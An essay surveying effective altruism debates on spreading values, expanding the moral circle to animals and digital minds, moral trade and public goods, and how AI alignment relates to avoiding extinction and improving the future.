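Deals like this are uncommon even where they look easy. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2008 that charities for and against gun control take the parts of their budgets that offset each other and give that money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organization that does this. He suggests that each side may overestimate how much its money achieves, or that donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about results. He is more hopeful about groups that deal with each other repeatedly, since they can reward cooperation and punish defection. He recommends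 that suffering reducers make the first offer.

### Persuasion that listeners can welcome

Tomasik doesn't think all advocacy is defection. An activist who argues against the death penalty takes supporters from the other side, but people who want to hold well-informed views also benefit from hearing a good argument. He counts evidence, logic and clear thought experiments as legitimate means of persuasion, and deceptive images, ominous music and smears as underhanded ones. He argues that underhanded persuasion is zero-sum because it hurts the losing side as much as it helps the winner. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and tricking him into wanting to kill would harm him by his present values.

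Letting listeners decide which persuasion is legitimate creates a difficulty. Tomasik's hard case is Farmer Joe, who believes African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. For Joe, every means of persuasion is underhanded. Tomasik accepts that convincing him would technically be a harm, but says a compromise would still be more than 99 percent against slavery because Joe's side has so little power. This reason is disturbing because the same method would have favoured slaveholders where they had most of the power.

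The Center on Long-Term Risk essay separates the part of advocacy that helps people reflect from the part that merely promotes a view, and argues that only promotion is a problem for cooperation. It then qualifies this objection, arguing that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites and that some causes, such as effective altruism, harm nobody. Anthis says much the same about widening moral concern. A reader replied that people who come to care about animals will spend less on humans, and suggested replacing an article called "Why you should care about s-risks" (risks of astronomical suffering) with one that gives the arguments for and against and invites readers to point out omissions. Willingness to make that change is a useful test of whether an advocate wants people to reflect or only to agree.

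Dickens also worries that the advocate may be wrong. He believes that the best future would be full of tiny beings experiencing the greatest possible happiness, which is his version of "utilitronium", and knows that others would find this terrible. He thinks he has reflected on his values more carefully than 99.9 percent of people, but that leaves about 7 million who have reflected just as carefully, and many of them disagree with him. He is confident enough to promote concern for animals but not utilitronium. This is a problem for Tomasik's argument, which treats a value's rarity as a reason to promote it. If many careful people have considered a value and rejected it, its rarity is also some evidence against it.

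How strongly disagreement counts as evidence against Bob's values depends on what he thinks values are. A commenter replied to Dickens that values spreading looks far less promising to people who care about whatever smart, rational people would care about. It is more appealing to people who regard values as arbitrary and just care about the ones they have. These people have little reason to doubt their values when others disagree, but they still have a reason to bargain.

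Another commenter argued that rational discussion can wait until humanity is safe, and called any other way of spreading values evil. Bob could answer that lock-in might come before the discussion ends. The same possibility gives every rival faction a reason to hurry and to be less careful about its methods.

### Trade without full agreement

Forethought sees more hope in a world where only some people reach the right values and then trade with everyone else. For example, most people might be satisfied with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The majority could take our galaxy and leave the rest to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. Bob would do very well under this trade, even with few supporters.

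Trade works because the majority's wants are limited. If other groups also want as many galaxies as possible, each for its own purposes, there is much less to trade. Forethought also warns that someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort concessions from someone who cares, and that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. Trade may also fail if a small group holds all the power, or if a majority bans things that only a minority values.

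These arguments have changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value below 1 percent of what is possible. He later moved closer to 10 percent and then settled on 5 to 10 percent. The new estimate makes survival at least five times as valuable as the one in the book did.

Forethought also rejects the inference that each of us should seek power if others won't converge on our values. If they don't converge, someone who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold gains, by their own values, less than a millionth of what total control would achieve. If people do converge, the future is worth far more, and Forethought thinks a lifetime of work on survival or flourishing could do more good than that gain in power. The comparison is less decisive against a movement, because Tomasik's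 imaginary organization adds 0.0002 (200 millionths) to the value of the future, though that takes many people and millions of dollars.

### Small concerns that many people share

Trade between two people who each want unlimited resources for their own purposes can at best double what each gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of cooperation with much larger gains. A moral public good, a term from Christiano, is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

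Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, which Forethought calls "consensium". This might be flourishing civilizations or hedonium, another name for utilitronium. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as consensium and doesn't value other people's simulations at all. Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to make consensium, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain.

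Lukewarm supporters may therefore be enough for an advocate. If only 10,000 of the million cared about consensium, they could still make themselves ten times better off by pooling their galaxies. The break-even point is 1,000 supporters, and with fewer than that they would do better to keep their simulations. Near that point, a few converts could change how the whole group uses its galaxies, whereas in Tomasik's formula each convert adds the same small amount.

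The group would still have to prevent free riding, since each member would like the others to make consensium while keeping a private galaxy of simulations. Forethought expects free riding to be hard to prevent with voluntary contracts, even with help from superintelligent AI, and favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. In a model with 10 billion people and $100 trillion, it finds that people spend nothing on consensium if one person controls all the money, or if everyone has an equal share but cannot coordinate. If they have equal shares and can coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on it.

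These results depend on people wanting ever more of both goods. If people instead devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared concerns, as much of their behaviour today suggests, that fraction will not grow when those concerns take fewer resources to satisfy. Forethought notes that people could also share a concern for something worthless or cruel, and coordination would then give them more of it.

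## Does the case hold for animals and digital minds?

Dickens pointed out in 2015 that Tomasik's arithmetic supports spreading concern for animals less well than it supports spreading utilitronium, although many readers now connect values spreading with animals. Many people already care about animals to some degree, so raising their number by a given percentage takes far more converts. Suppose 150 million of Tomasik's 500 million competitors care about animals. A 5 percent increase then requires 7.5 million converts, compared with 250,000 for a view that 5 million people hold.

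Concern for animals comes in degrees, however. Someone who hates cruelty to dogs may never have thought about insects, let alone digital minds. Anthis notes that most Americans seem happy to extend concern to vertebrates, but expects more opposition to including insects and still more to including simple computer programs. The arithmetic therefore favours promoting the most unusual kinds of concern, which people are also most likely to resist.

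Dickens gave his whole donation budget to the animal charity The Humane League in 2014 and to Animal Charity Evaluators in 2015, partly because he thought spreading values mattered most. When he changed his mind, he still saw promise in persuading AI researchers to care about animals. He thought this might substantially raise the chance that a superintelligent AI would care about them too, and could even be the most effective thing to do at the time, though he knew of nobody doing it. But he considered extinction much more likely than a future locked into values that were bad but not fatal to humans.

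A commenter questioned this ranking, supposing a 20 percent chance of extinction this century, including extinction by uncontrolled AI. If human-level AI arrives, humans would then control it in the other 80 percent of cases. The commenter expected most of those AIs to favour particular values or put particular groups in charge. Dickens admitted that he had not thought of this, despite having spent many hours on the subject.

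### Anthis's case for a wider moral circle

Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to expand humanity's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Anthis tentatively prefers this work to AI alignment, the most popular way of reducing extinction risk among effective altruists. The argument starts from the belief that the expected value of the far future is close to zero, because very good and very bad outcomes roughly offset each other. If so, there is much more to gain from making the future better than from making survival more likely. This argument does not require the value being spread to be rare.

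Anthis puts the chance that moral concern never reaches all sentient beings at roughly 5 to 30 percent. That concern might miss, for example, a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and can suffer but has no face or voice to show it. Powerful beings might use huge numbers of such minds for labour, experiments or entertainment, or threaten to torture them to blackmail a rival. Owners could even benefit from the suffering if punishment motivated workers better than reward. Anthis expects factory farming to disappear because it is an inefficient way to make food, and worries more about similar systems that are less wasteful.

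Anthis thinks that the moral circle, which has grown in the past, will probably keep growing, and that future people are more likely to deliberately fill space with happiness than with suffering. But Anthis thinks the worst use of a given amount of energy is much worse than the best use is good. These are guesses, and Anthis calls the 5 to 30 percent range very intuitive and doesn't justify it. A reader with slightly different intuitions could accept every consideration on the list and still think the future is very good in expectation.

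The argument from neglect is closer to Tomasik's. People have selfish reasons to want an AI that does what its designers intend, but few such reasons to protect minds outside their moral circle. In 2018, Anthis knew of many organizations working on alignment but only one in effective altruism, the Sentience Institute, that was explicitly committed to expanding the moral circle for the sake of the far future.

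Budgets gave a less clear picture. In 2016, Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-recommended charities had about $7.5 million between them, while the Centre for Effective Altruism put all spending on alignment at around $6.6 million. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), which collected votes and comments from a debate on the EA Forum, Kenneth Diao cited an estimate of under $200 million a year for farmed-animal advocacy worldwide. That estimate covers a much wider field than the 2016 figure for animal charities, so comparing them doesn't show how fast spending has grown. We also don't know how much campaigning for chickens now helps future digital minds.

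Anthis concedes that technical research tends to be easier than social change, and calls this the strongest argument for alignment. Alignment researchers had also achieved more, though Anthis attributes most of the difference to their greater resources. Overall, Anthis judges alignment a little more tractable.

On cooperation, Anthis argues that few people cherish a small moral circle the way they cherish their religion or their family. Nobody has ever told Anthis, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" That is a good reason to think that advocating a wider moral circle provokes less conflict than promoting utilitronium would. Still, people who agree in the abstract may object when they learn that a wider circle means giving up cheap meat or cheap digital labour.

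Because so much depends on intuition, Anthis also lists possible biases. People who eat meat, love science fiction and take pride in being clever may lean toward alignment, while those with vegan friends, a fondness for protest movements and a gloomy temperament may lean toward moral circle expansion. Anthis first favoured alignment and switched after thinking about these biases. But because such biases could explain either preference, the list does little to help us choose between them.

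### Lewis's reply

Gregory Lewis donated $1,000 to the Sentience Institute on the condition that Anthis publish the essay on the EA Forum, then explained in the comments why it had not persuaded him. He took its main purpose to be avoiding dystopias created by AI, on the theory that AI designers with wider moral concern would be less likely to bring about a civilization full of suffering minds.

Lewis argued that wider moral concern among designers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. Designers who care only about humans might still build an AI that learns values well enough to avoid repeating their moral mistakes. Designers who care about all sentient beings might be selfish, unreflective, or naive about cooperation or population ethics. Even morally faultless designers could be caught in an arms race or make a technical error. Lewis agreed that, other things being equal,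 a less speciesist designer makes for a better AI. But he thought that ranking efforts to reduce speciesism alongside AI safety research required an implausible doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", on which only morally faultless designers can create an AI that does not err.

Alignment research isn't sufficient for a good future either, so insufficiency alone can't settle the matter. It also depends on how often the designers' concern for other minds would decide the outcome. If there were a 20 percent chance that the moral circle stays too small, and wider concern among designers would prevent this in a quarter of those cases, even complete success with the designers would remove only 5 percentage points of risk. Lewis's list of other things that can go wrong is a reason to think the share of preventable cases is low, but neither he nor Anthis estimated it.

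Lewis also argued that existing animal campaigns are a poor way to prevent AI dystopias. Work on global poverty and climate change may also widen people's moral concern. Pet charities do far less for animals today than farm campaigns, but might be just as good at teaching people to care about animals. And if the values of AI designers matter most, a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind looks like a better investment than abolishing factory farming. Lewis would have welcomed the Sentience Institute moving away from ordinary animal advocacy. He thought efforts to improve the far future should include moral circle expansion, but as a fairly low priority.

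Anthis replied that farmed animals are more neglected than the other causes Lewis mentioned. They also more closely resemble the likely victims of a future dystopia, because both are vast populations that most of society ignores. Anthis added that the petting zoo would probably cause a backlash, and that it would be hard to move AI researchers' values very far from those of the people around them. Anthis thought advocacy for digital minds was a stronger alternative to campaigns for farmed animals. The Sentience Institute's founders had considered focusing on it but decided against it, largely because they expected a new charity for digital minds to struggle to attract support.

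Another reader pointed out that wild animals are even more numerous and neglected than farmed ones, so Anthis's reasons seemed to favour working on wild animals instead. Anthis answered that future dystopias would probably involve suffering that people cause rather than suffering in nature, and that anyone looking for a very neglected cause should choose digital minds over wild animals.

Lewis makes the stronger argument about strategy. The resemblance between a chicken and a suffering program doesn't show that people who learn to care about the chicken will go on to care about the program. Anthis had partly accepted this point in a footnote to the essay, writing that advocates should pay more attention to digital minds and to the people who make decisions about AI. Anthis's reply is more convincing as a short-term plan for building an organization, since a campaign can't change people's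 values if nobody joins it.

### Whether an AI would include neglected minds

Coherent extrapolated volition is a well-known version of Lewis's hope that an AI might correct its designers. Under this proposal from Yudkowsky, an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. If such reflection leads to concern for all sentient beings, solving alignment also solves the problem of expanding the moral circle.

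One commenter thought this quite likely. The commenter reasoned that moral circle expansion would matter only if people wanted an AI to keep their present narrow concern even if good arguments could change their minds. Some religious believers might want that for their faith, but it seemed implausible to the commenter that people would want it for their views about animals. Anthis answered that indifference is enough, because people who don't oppose a wider circle might still fail to put anything into an AI that leads to one.

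The commenter's position also assumes that reflection would lead people to the same values whatever values they started with. Tomasik doubted this in the same discussion. He regarded moral values as contingent and fairly arbitrary, so he thought people's starting values would strongly affect the values they ended up with, even after reflection. He also expected political and economic forces to shape posthuman values more than careful philosophy would.

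Another participant considered it a serious bug if a reflection process failed to lead to a wide moral circle. They preferred a process whose result did not depend on how far the circle had already expanded, and suggested working on one instead of advocacy, or at least alongside it. But a process designed to guarantee a wide circle would override some people's considered values. Someone identified as Lukas replied that this trade-off is inevitable and that no deliberation is completely free and open-ended. The designer of the process has to choose, and earlier advocacy could affect the choice.

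*Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes AI that satisfies human preferences, which means animals would count only as far as humans care about them. This proposal led one reader to think that moral circle expansion mattered. The reader expected a public outcry if a company planned an AI that served only people in Western countries, but no similar outcry on behalf of animals. It would also be harder to learn what animals want, because they can't answer questions, and few developers would want to risk letting the interests of mosquitoes overwhelm those of humans.

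In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens (2026) writes that he was once fairly confident that extrapolated human values would include the welfare of all sentient beings. He no longer knows what to think, because companies now train models to follow lists of principles rather than trying to extrapolate anyone's values. For example, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models mentions the welfare of animals and all sentient beings as one value among many. Dickens guesses that an AI trained this way would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it served. He isn't sure that anyone should build one that would, since an AI that takes drastic action on its ethical views could be catastrophic if those views were slightly wrong.

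Dickens gives a 15 percent chance that today's alignment techniques, or extensions of them, will work, in which case he thinks the result has a 50 percent chance of being good for animals. He gives a 30 percent chance that humanity gets more time, because progress slows or people decide not to build superintelligence yet. That would make a deeper solution possible, which he thinks would have an 80 percent chance of being good for animals. Weighting these two scenarios by likelihood gives a 70 percent chance that an aligned superintelligence is good for animals. Values spreading could still do a lot to improve the other 30 percent of futures in which alignment succeeds.

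In March 2026, participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* discussed the same question, whether artificial general intelligence that goes well for humans will go well for animals. One participant shared a rough spreadsheet for choosing between general AI safety and work on AI for animals. It covers how likely and how bad each kind of failure would be, and how much of the work that helps humans would also help animals. That overlap matters for Anthis's comparison because separate advocacy for animals adds little if the overlap is nearly complete. If it is small, alignment could secure a good future for humans while leaving everyone else with a terrible one.

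### Whether survival is good in expectation

Anthis's near-zero estimate is disputed. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz first try to extrapolate from the present and find that the result depends on how much weight small animals get. Their model gives a future in space a positive value if they weight each being by its number of neurons. If they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals relatively more weight, the suffering of wild animals makes the total negative.

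Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is that future people may share our considered values or care about things we find neutral, but are unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. The greatest danger, they argue, is therefore indifference to powerless minds, such as digital workers. They think a little concern for such minds could do a lot of good, because minds designed to be happy would produce much more welfare per unit of resources than minds designed to work.

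Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that if humanity died out, aliens, a later species on Earth or an uncontrolled AI could settle space instead, and would probably share fewer of our values. Even pessimists about humanity therefore have some reason to prefer that it survives. They see a much weaker reason in the idea that our descendants could decide later whether to settle space, because descendants wise enough to refrain would probably have settled it well, and those who would settle it badly are unlikely to refrain. Overall, they rate work against extinction as somewhere between neutral and extremely positive on most consequentialist views.

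A later longtermist critique of the essay rejects the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. That assumption implies that a world of flawless lives is worse than one in which a larger population only suffers, as long as enough other people have lives barely worth living. The critique also notes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a great increase in the suffering caused by humans would have been very wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Digital minds may be even harder to empathize with than animals.

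The critique strongly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, because that would be uncooperative and could cause other catastrophes. It recommends preventing astronomical suffering and improving the future in other ways. It also notes that work against extinction could have positive expected value without being the best option. Values spreading can therefore be the better choice even if Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right about survival.

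### Alignment as survival work or values work

Preventing extinction and shaping the future, which Tomasik could treat as separate projects, are hard to separate when the risk comes from AI, because an AI that took over might build a civilization of its own. Anthis acknowledges this but mostly sets it aside to keep his own essay readable. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might create sentient workers to help. Aligning it would then change what kind of civilization fills space, which moral circle expansion also aims to do. Anthis also cites an analysis by Tomasik that weakly suggests an aligned AI would lead to more suffering than an unaligned one.

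In the *Existential Choices* debate of March 2025, EA Forum members voted on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce "the chance of our extinction" than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. Under this definition, it would not count as extinction if machines killed every human and went on to settle the galaxy.

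In an EA Forum comment, MacAskill distinguished human extinction from the total extinction of intelligent life from Earth. He pointed out that most work on AI safety and alignment counts as improving the future under the debate's definition, and predicted that few people would properly understand the statement and vote for it. He suggested comparing four aims instead: (1) ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has any future, (2) making human-controlled futures better, (3) making AI-controlled futures better, and (4) making human control more likely. Moral circle expansion mainly serves the second aim, alignment the fourth, and preventing total extinction the first.

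Participants did not all use the official definition. In Tremlett's thread, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but he voted against the statement because he saw nearly all work on that risk as improving the future. William Kiely ignored the footnote, counted an AI takeover that killed all humans as extinction, and voted for the statement. Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on what counts as extinction. Two people with the same priorities could easily vote on opposite sides, so the votes are weak evidence of support for alignment or for values spreading.

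In MacAskill's two-factor model, a takeover by a worthless AI counts as a failure to survive even if humans live on under it, as *Should We Aim for Flourishing Over Mere Survival?* makes clear. The same alignment research would therefore raise S in the model but count as improving the future in the debate. Moving the research between categories doesn't change how useful it is, but it can change which category appears to deserve more money.

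Some recent proposals try to improve the values of AI directly. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that moral errors threaten more expected value than extinction does. Nearly every past society committed atrocities it failed to recognize, and ours may do the same to digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog recommends research on AI consciousness and on AI character, which aims to build AIs that reflect on moral questions and are motivated by the answers. The blogger considers this no harder in principle than alignment. Bentham's Bulldog also worries more about wild animals than farmed ones, since most people would gladly end factory farming if it were easy, but most also want to keep nature as it is.

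Tremlett was sceptical that anyone can reliably choose the values of a superintelligent AI, and knew of no uncontroversial values to give it beyond those already included in attempts to control it. Zach Groff, in the same thread, thought that work on digital minds might be tractable enough to compete with preventing extinction. Bentham's Bulldog argues that even if an AI reached the right moral conclusions, world leaders would probably ignore advice as strange as filling the universe with happy digital minds. Someone would then still have to persuade those leaders, even if the AI's character had been improved.
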